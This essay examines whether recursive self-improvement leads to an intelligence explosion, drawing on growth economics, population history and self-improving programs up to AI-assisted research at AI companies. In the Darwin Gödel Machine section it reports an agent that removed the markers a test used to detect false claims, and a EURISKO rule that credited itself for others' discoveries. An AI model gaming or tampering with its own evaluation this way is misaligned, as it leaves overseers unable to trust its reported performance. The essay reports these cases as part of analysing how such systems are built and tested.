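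Chollet makes a more modest claim about bottlenecks in the podcast. He accepts that recursive self-improvement is real and can speed up problem-solving, but says it doesn't usually lead to an explosion because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. This is close to Thorstad's argument.

### Engelbart and UberTool

A company might seem better placed than science as a whole, since it can choose to put all its effort into improving its own tools. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints a 2008 thought experiment by Hanson in which a company called UberTool has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the main improvements secret and use them to make further ones, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asks what it would take to convince an investor that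 the plan had even a tiny chance of success.

Hanson argues that bursts of mutual improvement among tools are common but usually run out quickly. He counts no more than three in human history with effects large and lasting enough to substantially change the growth rate of the world economy.

Of the people Nielsen (2015) knows of, the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart came closest to trying the plan. In a 1962 paper, Engelbart proposed using computers to build a set of tools that would improve rapidly. He wanted to make people better at understanding and solving complex problems, and the passage Nielsen quotes describes new methods and concepts as well as electronic aids. Engelbart's team built many of the tools. In 1968, they showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in a single demonstration.

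Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson doubts that a look at today's software would have helped the team much. In *Friendly Teams*, he argues that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asks why anyone should expect a small team of AI minds to succeed where UberTool would not.

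Yudkowsky answers that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak. Most of the progress a computer company uses comes from outside, such as chips, software and scientific discoveries. If the company creates 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own work speeds up its overall progress by only 0.5%. If it created half, the same improvement would speed up its overall progress by 25%. Yudkowsky compares the first company to a nuclear pile in which only 1% of the uranium can take part in the chain reaction. He doubts that Engelbart could have started an explosion even by making his own chips, because using computers to make better computers didn't give a large enough return.

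The 1% is only an illustration, but the reasoning is sound and also applies to AI companies. A company that buys its chips can speed up only the part of its progress that comes from its own work. AI companies write much of the software that makes their systems better, so their share is probably far larger than 1%. But if most of their progress came from faster chips and ideas published elsewhere, they would be in Engelbart's position. Thousands of AI copies working on the same tools could also supply some of Hanson's many small insights, though they would lack the experience of outside users.

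Engelbart's failure would be weak evidence even if his loop had been strong, because he had about ten years between his paper and the loss of his funding. Ten years would be long enough to test exponential growth only if a team started by improving about 69% a year. Even under the r = 2 law, it would have to start at about 10% a year. Engelbart ran short of time and money, so claims (2) and (4) were both false for him, and his case can't show whether claim (3) was false as well.

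### Organisations as minds

Some organisations have far more time and money than Engelbart had. The LessWrong post *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* argues that many of them already have superhuman intelligence and work hard to increase it. An organisation here means a group of people together with their computers. It can hire analysts, buy more computing power and pay for research on AI.

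The post quotes an objection by Luke Muehlhauser, who thinks a superintelligence must be at least as good as humans at almost everything. Organisations are better than people at drilling for oil, but they are not usually the best at writing novels or proving theorems. They are also made up of people, whose brains have to fit inside skulls. The post replies that we should judge an organisation only by the skills its goals require, and that its computers can fill a warehouse.

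Judging a system only by how well it meets its own goals makes superintelligence far too easy to achieve. A chess program would qualify, because its only goal is to win at chess and it does that much better than any human.

Adding people to an organisation doesn't always add intelligence, so one that employs experts in every subject may still fall short of Muehlhauser's standard. In 1999, the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people, who coordinated online with help from four strong players. Yudkowsky argues that they couldn't combine their brainpower because human speech has low bandwidth. Similarly, a reader of *Friendly Teams* argues that a group probably can't solve one of the hardest puzzles in intelligence tests unless a member could solve it alone, in which case the group adds nothing to that member's ability.

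Chollet would reply that groups are what matter for building AI. He argues that civilisation as a whole will create superhuman AI, and that no single AI will be able to build one greater than itself, just as no single person can. Yudkowsky says this assumes that no individual system can get much further on a problem than civilisation has, and that chess and Go programs have already disproved it. They have for playing games, but teams of people designed those programs and their chips, so they are not examples of one machine outdoing civilisation at designing machines.

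Organisations also get diminishing returns as they grow. A group of 10 people has 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other, and a group of 100 has 4,950. Software can avoid much of this overhead. One reader of the LessWrong post describes databases in which the total overhead of n machines grows in proportion to n log n, so going from one million machines to two million adds only about 5% to the overhead per machine. Another reader objected that not every problem splits up so neatly, and that signals between distant data centres can't travel faster than light. Organisations' failure to keep getting smarter as they grow is therefore fair evidence about groups of people, but weaker evidence about groups of programs.

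### An explosion already under way

One could also reject claim (6), that nobody observes a superintelligence. Tim Tyler nearly does so in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*. He thinks Good was wrong to tie the explosion to a machine that surpasses every human. In Tyler's view, it needs only an intelligent system that can change its own algorithm, and human civilisation with its machines is such a system. Nobody could design a modern processor without computers, and programmers use software to translate, test and reorganise their code.

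Tyler traces the process back to the first brains. He quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated that the largest nervous systems had doubled in size about every 15 million years since the Cambrian explosion 550 million years ago. By comparison, Moravec estimated that robot controllers double in processing power every year or two. Tyler thinks mate choice, tools, culture and the internet each sped the process up.

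Tyler and Chollet both say that civilisation has been improving itself for a long time, and both expect machines to join in gradually. Tyler calls this an intelligence explosion, while Chollet takes it as proof that there won't be one. They differ partly over how fast progress has been and partly over what "explosion" means.

Tyler's view also changes what counts as a superintelligence. Civilisation can build spacecraft and sequence genomes, which no one person could do alone. If we compare it with an individual, we could say that a superintelligence already exists and claim (6) is false. But Good was interested in a machine that would far surpass human intelligence, including that of people working together with good tools. Nothing has yet surpassed civilisation in that way, so claim (6) is true if the comparison is with humanity as a whole.

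Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction about speed. He describes humanity as an explosion compared with the rest of life on Earth, though it doesn't seem ridiculously fast to us. He suggests reserving the word "explosion" for things that go very fast relative to the observer. That is the useful meaning for a forecast about AI, because people want to know whether machines will soon change the world faster than humans can follow.

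Tyler doubts that progress will jump when humans stop taking part. He expects them to keep reviewing the machines' code, but less often as their confidence grows. Suppose a machine takes one hour to improve its code, and a human review takes 24 hours. If people review every version, each one takes 25 hours. If they review every tenth version, the average falls to 3.4 hours, and if they review every hundredth, it falls to 1.24 hours. The change is gradual in that no single step removes humans from the process, but progress still becomes about 20 times faster. This could take decades or a few months, depending on how quickly people come to trust the machines.

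### What AI has that these candidates lack

AI would differ from people, science and companies in at least four ways. The table shows how each difference would affect the growth law dA/dt = kA^r, and what could cancel that effect.

| Difference | Effect on growth | What could cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | More efficient software supplies more researchers, which raises r | Too little computing power for experiments |
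| Speed | Each round takes less time, which raises k | Waiting for experiments or outside suppliers |
| Editable design | The mind that does the research can improve, which raises r | Not knowing which changes would help |
| Shared goals | Less effort goes to waste, which raises k | Copies with the same blind spots, or with goals that drift apart |

Shared goals matter least to the argument. Yudkowsky thinks that companies and universities routinely waste more than 10% of their scientists' potential. Even if they wasted 90%, eliminating that waste would only make research ten times faster, and the gains would not compound.

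Speed wouldn't make improvements compound either, but progress might be fast enough without compounding. If science progresses linearly, researchers who did everything a thousand times faster would still make a century of progress in about five weeks. Someone who doubts only that progress will keep accelerating can accept this, but someone who expects AI to leave the pace of progress roughly unchanged must show that experiments or suppliers would hold the researchers back.

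To conclude from human history that AI's improvements won't compound, the sceptic has to show that copying and editable design won't change the outcome. An editable design might be worth little, because an AI may not understand itself well enough to make useful edits. Copying is much harder to dismiss, because training a scientist takes more than twenty years and each new person has to learn everything from the beginning, whereas anyone with enough computers can copy a trained AI within hours. People, science and companies could do nothing like this, so the sceptic has to argue that a shortage of experiments would still hold AI back.

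## What ten thousand years of growth show

Human civilisation has had more time to improve itself than any science or company. Nobody knows how its ability to solve problems has changed over ten thousand years, but archaeologists and historians have estimated its population. Population is a rough guide to technology, because for most of history better technology let the same land feed more people. If self-improvement compounds, the population should have grown at an ever faster rate.

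### A date for infinity

In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a paper in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Crowded animals compete for food, so their numbers grow more slowly. The paper argued that people can communicate and work together, so a larger human population might grow faster than a smaller one. Its authors fitted a formula to 24 estimates of the world population over the previous two thousand years:

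N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the date in years. The population becomes infinite when t reaches 2026.87, or 13 November 2026, which would have been von Foerster's 115th birthday. Because the power is close to 1, this is almost exactly hyperbolic growth with r = 2, in which the growth rate is proportional to the population.

The formula worked well for decades after 1960. For the middle of 1990 it gives 5.1 billion people, slightly below the real figure of 5.3 billion. The historian Alan MacEachern says that in the 1970s and 1980s it was more accurate than most demographers' forecasts, according to UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster*. The real population began to fall behind the formula around 1993. For the middle of 2023, the formula gives 54 billion, but the real figure was 8.06 billion. For November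 2025, a year before the predicted end, it gives 179 billion, but the world had a little over 8 billion.

As the date approached, the economist Javier Birchenall examined the failed prediction in *Science*. According to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, he thinks the mathematics was sound but that von Foerster mistook a passing demographic change for a timeless law. Birchenall urges similar care in forecasting AI, since rapid progress now need not lead to endlessly accelerating growth. The demographer Dalkhat Ediev told the Austrian news agency APA that the good fit may still reflect a real feedback loop, in which more people produce more knowledge, which keeps more people alive.

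### More people, more ideas

The best-known account of that loop is by the economist Michael Kremer. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, describes it in four steps:

1. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, so twice as many people have twice as many ideas.
2. An invention costs the same however many people use it, so each idea can raise everyone's productivity.
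3. Higher productivity lifts income per head above the level at which the population is stable.
4. The population grows until the shortage of land brings income per head back down to that level.

The world then has more people at the same standard of living, and they invent things faster than their ancestors did. To turn this into an equation, Kremer assumes that output is A × p^α, where A is technology, p is population and α is below 1 because the amount of land is fixed. If α is 2/3, technology that is 1% better can support about 3% more people. He also assumes that technology's growth rate is g × p, where g is the research productivity of one person. Together these give

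dp/dt = gp²/(1 − α)

This is the r = 2 law again, now with an explanation. Kremer compared it with population estimates going back a million years, some of which appear below.

| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year until the next estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% |
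| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% |

He found that annual growth was, on average, about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. When he fitted the power to the data, his estimates of r ranged from about 1.9 to 2.4.

Kremer rejects the alternative explanation that technology sped up by itself, with each invention making the next easier however many people there were. For that explanation to match the population record, technology's growth rate would have to rise about eightfold each time technology doubled. Technology doubled after the Second World War, but no such jump followed. If he is right, ideas compounded by making it possible to feed more people, who then had more ideas, rather than by making further ideas easier.

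### Five regions cut off by the sea

World population and technology have both risen for so long that it is hard to tell which caused which. Kremer therefore looked for places that had developed separately. When the ice caps melted, around 10,000 BC, rising seas covered the land bridges and nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island nearby. If each region began with similar technology and a similar number of people per square kilometre, the largest had the most people, and therefore the most inventors, and should have been furthest ahead by 1500, just after Columbus's voyage.

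| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 | Kremer's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (chosen to match) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.001 | 0 | none given |

The regions ranked in the same order by technology as by size. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars. Australians lived by hunting and gathering, but they had boomerangs and spear-throwers. The Tasmanians had neither, and they had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If size made no difference, the chance of the five regions coming out in this order would be 1 in 120.

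This is better evidence for the mechanism than the rising world population, but it covers only five regions. Large landmasses also tend to have more plant and animal species that people can domesticate, which could produce the same order even if the number of inventors didn't matter. The predicted densities fit less well than the ranking. Kremer's predicted density for the Americas is about a sixth of the real one, and to match the Old World he needed a value of g/(1 − α) about six times as high as his world data suggest.

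Tasmania and Flinders Island also suggest that below some population size, a group can lose skills faster than it invents them, and more time then leaves it with fewer skills. Kremer notes that if technology could decay, his model would have several possible outcomes, including extinction.

### Why the loop stayed slow and then broke

Under the r = 2 law, growth is very slow until shortly before the formula reaches infinity. In AD 1, the world's population was growing by less than 2% in 30 years, and nobody alive then could have noticed that the rate was rising.

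A civilisation's growth can therefore compound for ten thousand years and still leave it far from superintelligence, which considerably weakens the "why not already" argument. Someone who believes that self-improvement compounds can accept claim (3) for human history and reject claim (2), because ten thousand years was not long enough from such a slow start. The infinite population in von Foerster's projection would not have been a superintelligence either, because having more people does not make them cleverer.

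The loop then broke because more output no longer led to more people. This happened during the demographic transition, in which death rates fall as countries grow richer and birth rates fall later. Kremer's model explains the timing. People can have only so many children, so the population cannot grow by more than a few per cent a year. While technology improved slowly, population kept up with it and income per head hardly rose. Once technology improved faster than the population could grow, incomes rose. At high incomes, parents have fewer children, partly because their time is worth more and partly because they spend more on each child's education.

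Ediev adds that the rapid growth of recent centuries came mainly from a fall in deaths, especially among children. Once most children survive, further falls in child deaths can add little growth. The growth rate peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s, a few years after the doomsday paper. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) reports that birth rates have since fallen to slightly less than half their 1960 level.

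Kremer gives a rough calibration that shows how much depended on that one link. It assumes that technology grows by 2% a year and population by 1% in modern economies, and it implies

dA/dt = g × p^1.2 × A^0.4

If better technology supports more people, then with α = 2/3, population rises with the cube of technology. The power on A becomes 0.4 + 3 × 1.2 = 4, and growth is strongly hyperbolic. If the population is constant, the power is only 0.4, and the same research process produces slower than exponential growth.

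This would explain a puzzle in the modern record. Davidson (2021) points out in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that income per head in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, although growth in total world output accelerated greatly over the last 10,000. He argues that the demographic transition accounts for both facts. Rich countries kept up their pace by devoting more and more effort to research, not because their growth produced further growth.

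Sceptics can also draw support from this history. Von Foerster's curve matched two thousand years of data and had a plausible mechanism behind it, yet growth began to slow when the population had reached only 3 billion. The curve gave no sign of this slowdown, which happened because such fast growth had changed how families responded to wealth. Anyone who expects AI to follow a hyperbola has to allow for a similar change, which they may not be able to identify in advance.

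### One curve or several

Both of these conclusions assume that one law describes the whole record, which is doubtful. Von Foerster's formula, extended back to 10,000 BC, gives about 16 million people, four times Kremer's estimate. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, finds that a hyperbola of this kind fits only the years from 1700 to 2000. He plots the reciprocal of population, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line falling to zero. The data from 1700 to 2000 follow a line that would reach zero in 2030, but the later data bend away from it.

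Before 1700, Yakovenko fits a slower curve:

dN/dt = N/T + N²/C

T is 2,800 years and C is a constant. While N is small, the first term dominates and growth is exponential, but the second term matters more as N rises. Around 1700, the population began to grow about four times as fast as this curve implies, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. If so, the acceleration that made the doomsday formula look so good came partly from a new source of energy, which no law of growth could have predicted from the earlier data.

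He also predicts that the population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030. That looks too low, because some counts already put it at about 8.3 billion, and the United Nations projected in 2024 that growth would continue until the 2080s.

Robin Hanson (2000) divides history more sharply, into a series of exponential modes of world output that he calls hunting, farming and industry. Output doubles at a steady pace within each mode, and each mode is on the order of a hundred times faster than the last. The pattern weakly suggests that another mode could follow, with output doubling in days or weeks. On this view, steady growth today would be poor evidence that no jump is coming, but the curve also doesn't show when one might come.

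Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the early data are too unreliable to distinguish a single hyperbola from a few exponential stages. The estimates support him. Kremer's table gives average growth of 0.080% a year from 4000 BC to AD 1 and 0.073% from AD 1 to 1600. The population was 24 times larger at the start of the second period than at the start of the first, so the r = 2 law predicts much faster growth in the second. The nearly constant rate looks more like Hanson's farming mode. But Kremer blames some of the slow growth on disasters such as the Black Death and the Mongol invasions, and other reconstructions differ. Yakovenko's curve implies about 49 million people in 3000 BC, whereas Kremer's table has 14 million.

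The output figures are no more reliable. Hanson took his from the economic historian Brad De Long, who had noticed a simple relation between population growth and income per head that held from roughly 1850 to 1950. De Long, whose population estimates came from the same sources as Kremer's, used this relation to estimate world output in earlier periods for which he had no figures. The long-run output figures are therefore partly derived from population figures, so they aren't independent evidence of acceleration.

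### Roodman's random explosions

A smooth curve also ignores plagues, wars and lucky inventions. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, models the value of everything the world produces in a year as a process with random shocks. The growth rate depends on how large the economy already is, so a lucky shock also speeds up later growth and an unlucky one delays it. The model therefore gives a range of possible futures.

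Nearly all of those futures end in an explosion, and in half of them output becomes infinite by 2047. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* reports a 50% chance that the world economy will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043, compared with about 3% now.

Roodman calls an inevitable explosion implausible, though he doesn't think this alone invalidates his approach. He acknowledges that his model has trouble accounting for the stable growth of recent decades, and suggests that a model with several variables might do better. When he includes natural resources that the economy can use up, output no longer becomes infinite, and an explosion can turn into a collapse. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that a wide range of futures is credible.

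In a revised version, Roodman (2026) keeps the median date of 2047 and reports that most past observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions. That fit may be too close, because only about a fifth of the observations should fall in that band if the model describes the shocks correctly. The early estimates may be smoother than history was, since scholars often had to fill long gaps between a few guesses, or the model may exaggerate the role of chance. In either case, the 2047 date assumes that the old feedback loop still works. The demographic transition is a good reason to think it doesn't, at least while people do all the research.

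### Whether AI would mend the loop

The case for renewed acceleration is that AI systems could take the place of additional people. Richer countries don't have more children, but they can buy more computers. If AI systems can do research, higher output pays for more of them, and their ideas raise output again. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* accepts that steady growth needs a growing population, as in Jones's model, but argues that growth can be faster than exponential if more output again leads to more people. For this purpose, AI researchers would count as people.

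Kremer's calibration suggests how strong the new link would have to be. If the number of researchers rises in proportion to A^m, the returns exponent r is 0.4 + 1.2m, which is above 1 if m is above 1/2. Suppose technology initially improves by 2% a year. With a fixed number of researchers, a thousandfold gain takes about 5,200 years. If doubling technology also doubles the number of researchers, m is 1, r is 1.6 and the same gain takes 82 years.

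These numbers depend heavily on the value 1.2, which Kremer derived from human history and which corresponds to λ in Jones's model. If AI copies trained on the same data duplicated so much of one another's work that this value was only 0.5, r would be 0.9 even with m = 1, and growth would be slower than exponential.

Economists also dispute whether AI could replace people throughout the economy. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) that essential tasks that are hard to improve may hold back growth, however fast everything else improves. William Nordhaus similarly argued in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015) that the outcome depends on how easily information can substitute for other inputs. He devised tests of whether a growth explosion was approaching, and they suggested that it was not near. His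 data come from before AI systems could do much research, so they are better evidence about computers as tools than as researchers.

AI fits the old loop better than people did in one respect, because companies can add computing power much faster than a human population can grow. But AIs that do research need chips and electricity, which could limit growth as land did for most of history. In Kremer's model, a fixed amount of land slowed the loop without stopping it, because better technology let each field feed more people. The corresponding question for AI is how many more of these researchers each chip and power station could support as technology improves.

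## What happened to programs that improve themselves

Self-improvement should be easiest to observe in software. A program can read and change its own design, a round of improvement can take minutes instead of a generation, and anyone can leave the program running. Researchers have tried to build self-improving programs since the early days of AI, and most of the programs they built soon stopped improving.

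### EURISKO and the bootstrap fallacy

The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name, listed self-improvement as one of seven aspects of AI to study. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, reviews the half-century of attempts that followed and reports "consistent failure". Some programs learned from experience, but only within an area their designers had marked out. The rest were general, but "learned" only when somebody programmed them.

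Hall thinks two programs by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat came closest to the kind of learning researchers wanted. The first, AM, explored elementary mathematics in the 1970s. It started with about a hundred simple concepts, mostly about sets, and used rules of thumb to invent new concepts and judge how interesting they were. It came across prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, but its later discoveries were less interesting. Lenat concluded that rules written for sets were of little use for the newer concepts, so the program needed to write its own new rules.

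Its successor, EURISKO, could do this because it stored rules in the same form as concepts, so one rule could alter, combine or remove others. It also gave each rule a numerical score for how useful it had been. In 1981, Lenat used EURISKO to design a fleet for a national tournament of the science-fiction game *Traveller*. The fleet won, and EURISKO won again in 1982 after the organisers changed the tournament's rules. But Lenat had reviewed the program's results and steered it between runs, and he claimed about 60% of the credit.

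EURISKO wrote a rule that quickly reached almost the highest possible score. Lenat eventually worked out that the rule was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something valuable.

Both programs eventually stopped making much progress, and Lenat and John Seely Brown published an explanation in 1983. AM's concepts were short programs in Lisp, a programming language that suits mathematics, so a small change to one often produced another meaningful concept. In a longer program, almost any small change does damage. If one change in ten is useful, an idea that needs a single change takes about ten attempts to find, but one that needs six changes at once takes about a million.

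According to Hall, such failures led many people in AI to call the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit the "bootstrap fallacy". One argument for their view is that any learner that works at all will be limited by its inductive bias, the assumptions that let it generalise from a few examples. Strong assumptions make learning fast but narrow, while weak ones leave too many possibilities to search.

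Hall replies that evolution faces the same search problem as AM, so by the same reasoning it should have stalled at single-celled life. Since it did not, he argues, there must be some way to keep the search manageable as complexity grows. He also argues that a group of scientists with different biases can find a bias that suits the problem, even if most of the group is wrong. He concludes that the failures are mainly evidence about systems below some necessary level of ability, and that unlimited feedback would require a community of AIs as good as research scientists.

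One of Hall's reasons for expecting a slow start no longer holds. He predicted that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, because automatic programming was among the least developed parts of AI. Automatic programming is now one of the most developed, and AI systems can read and rewrite the kind of code they run on.

### A compiler that compiles itself

A program's ability to rewrite its own code isn't enough to make its improvements compound, and compilers show why. A compiler translates code that people write into instructions a computer can run. An optimising compiler also rearranges those instructions to make them faster. Since a compiler is itself a program, it can optimise its own code.

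Suppose an optimising compiler makes programs run 30% faster. Its developers first compile it with an older compiler that doesn't optimise, which gives them a slow version 1. Version 1 then compiles the same source code to produce version 2, which runs 30% faster. Version 2 compiles the source code again, and the result, version 3, is identical to version 2. Version 2 runs faster than version 1, so it finds the same improvements sooner, but it doesn't find any new ones. The standard build procedure for GCC, a widely used compiler, compiles it three times and compares the last two results, because a difference would indicate a bug.

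Giving such a compiler unlimited time achieves nothing. A compiler that spends an hour searching for faster code might do slightly better. Suppose that examining twice as many options makes the resulting code 5% faster. Version 2 is again 30% faster than version 1, so it can examine 30% more options in its hour. Version 3 is then 32.4% faster than version 1, and later versions level off at 32.6%.

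This second compiler has a closed loop, since improving its search helps it produce a better searcher. But a 1% gain in speed leads to a further gain of only about 0.07%. To sustain the gains, each 1% would have to lead to at least another 1%.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Recent programs start with a language model that can already write code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes its name from the "Gödel machine" that Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2003, which would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are practically impossible for most changes, so the 2025 program uses testing instead.

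Their system starts with one coding agent, which is a language model with a tool for running commands and another for editing files. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring agents with high scores and few children.
2. The parent studies the records of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which creates a new agent.
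4. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks, and more if it does well. It joins the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. The first agent had solved 20%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and had learned to try a task several times and choose the best attempt.

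Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes, so improved agents never worked on their successors. Scores rose at first, but the gains soon tapered off. This is fairly direct evidence that improvement in one round helped with later rounds, as claim (3) requires. But the evidence covers only a short stretch of growth. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and worked on two agents at a time, so no line of descent could have been much longer than 40 generations.

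The agent's odds of solving a task started at 1 to 4 and ended at 1 to 1, doubling about once a week. If that pace had continued, the agent would have solved 99.6% of the tasks by the end of week ten. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would bring further gains. They expect the underlying model to limit the agents, because the system couldn't retrain it. The system also couldn't change its methods for choosing parents and scoring agents.

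When Zhang and colleagues ran the best agent's code with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the tasks. The original agent solved 19% with the same model. The self-written code therefore still helped after the model changed, but a company had to supply the newer model.

A program that can reach its own scoring may raise its score by tampering with the test, which is a good reason to keep the scoring out of its reach. Sakana AI, one of the organisations behind the project, reported a side experiment that scored agents on whether they falsely claimed to have used their tools. One agent got a high score by removing the markers that the test used to detect false claims. A rule in EURISKO had exploited the same weakness more than forty years earlier.

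### AlphaEvolve and the 2026 successors

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves other programs rather than itself. Google's Gemini models propose changes to a piece of code, an automatic test scores the results, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969. It also sped up part of the software that trains Gemini, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

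That last result creates a feedback loop, because a better Gemini makes a better AlphaEvolve. But the loop is very weak. If every new generation cut training time by another 1%, halving the training time would take 69 generations, and a new generation of Gemini takes months. AlphaEvolve also works only on problems with an automatic test, which rules out most of the decisions researchers make.

Later systems allow more of the self-improvement process to change. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by all its descendants. This addresses a weakness in the Darwin Gödel Machine, which relies on the assumption that an agent that is better at coding tasks will also be better at improving itself. Another system in the survey, Live-SWE-Agent, changes its own tools while working on a problem. According to *Hyper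 Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents also makes the procedure for modifying agents editable. The paper reports gains across several fields.

| Program | What it can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| EURISKO | Its rules, including rules about rules | The underlying program and its computer |
| Self-compiling compiler | The speed of its own code | The list of improvements it knows |
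| Darwin Gödel Machine | An agent's tools and working methods | The model, the scoring and the choice of parents |
| AlphaEvolve | Other programs, including some that train Gemini | The test that scores each program |
| Hyperagents | Tools, methods and the procedure for changing them | The model |

None of these programs could buy more computing power. The recent ones also don't change the language model that does most of their reasoning, except for AlphaEvolve, which slowly and indirectly helps improve Gemini, the model it uses. Yudkowsky describes a similar limit in people, who can improve their notebooks but not their brains.

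### More time for people and for agents

The "why not already" argument assumes unlimited time, so it matters whether a program can use extra time at all. METR tested this in 2024 with RE-Bench, a set of research problems such as making a program for a graphics chip run faster. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that most human experts can make progress on these problems given a full eight hours.

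With two hours per problem, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead. With 32 hours, they scored twice as high as the best agent.

The 32 hours were a total over several attempts, and METR counted only the best one. Repeated attempts have steeply diminishing returns. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of four attempts is on average 1.0 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 16 is 1.8 above and the best of 64 is 2.3 above. An agent that starts again each time learns nothing from its failures, so extra time only gives it more chances to get a high score by luck.

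OpenAI's PaperBench found a similar pattern in 2025. It tested how well AI agents and people with doctoral training could reproduce the results of machine-learning papers from scratch. OpenAI's o1 model led in the early hours but made little progress after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day.

These results come from models that are now old, and nobody seems to have published the same comparison for the leading models of 2026. Other evidence is mixed. OpenAI says one of its models has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, says this took 88 hours. If both claims are true, an AI system can now make good use of several days, at least in a field where it can check each step.

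AI research is less tidy than coding. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam looks at OpenAI's records of its own research tasks, grouped by how long each would take a person. On tasks that would take less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without help 86% of the time. Their success rate was 80% on tasks of about 15 minutes. On METR's coding tasks, METR had estimated that Anthropic's model Mythos Preview could reach the same rate on tasks of about three hours.

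Task length differs from time allowed, so these records don't replicate RE-Bench. They suggest that agents often get stuck on real research problems, and an agent that gets stuck gains little from more time. Extra time probably still helps people more than it helps agents in open-ended research, though perhaps no longer in mathematics.

### The loop inside AI companies

An AI company can change everything the Darwin Gödel Machine had to leave fixed, including the model. People still make many of the decisions, so the candidate for a self-improving mind is the company together with its AI systems. Anthropic publishes the most about how this is going.

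In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. These figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. Naam points out that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the tasks in Anthropic's graph but completed none with full autonomy.

The share of work that AI leads doesn't measure how much faster the work goes. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic claimed a significant speed-up, but less than a doubling. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from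 one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but METR thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

That review was part of a larger assessment, for which METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. They concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They estimated the new pace at 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason,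 and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level.

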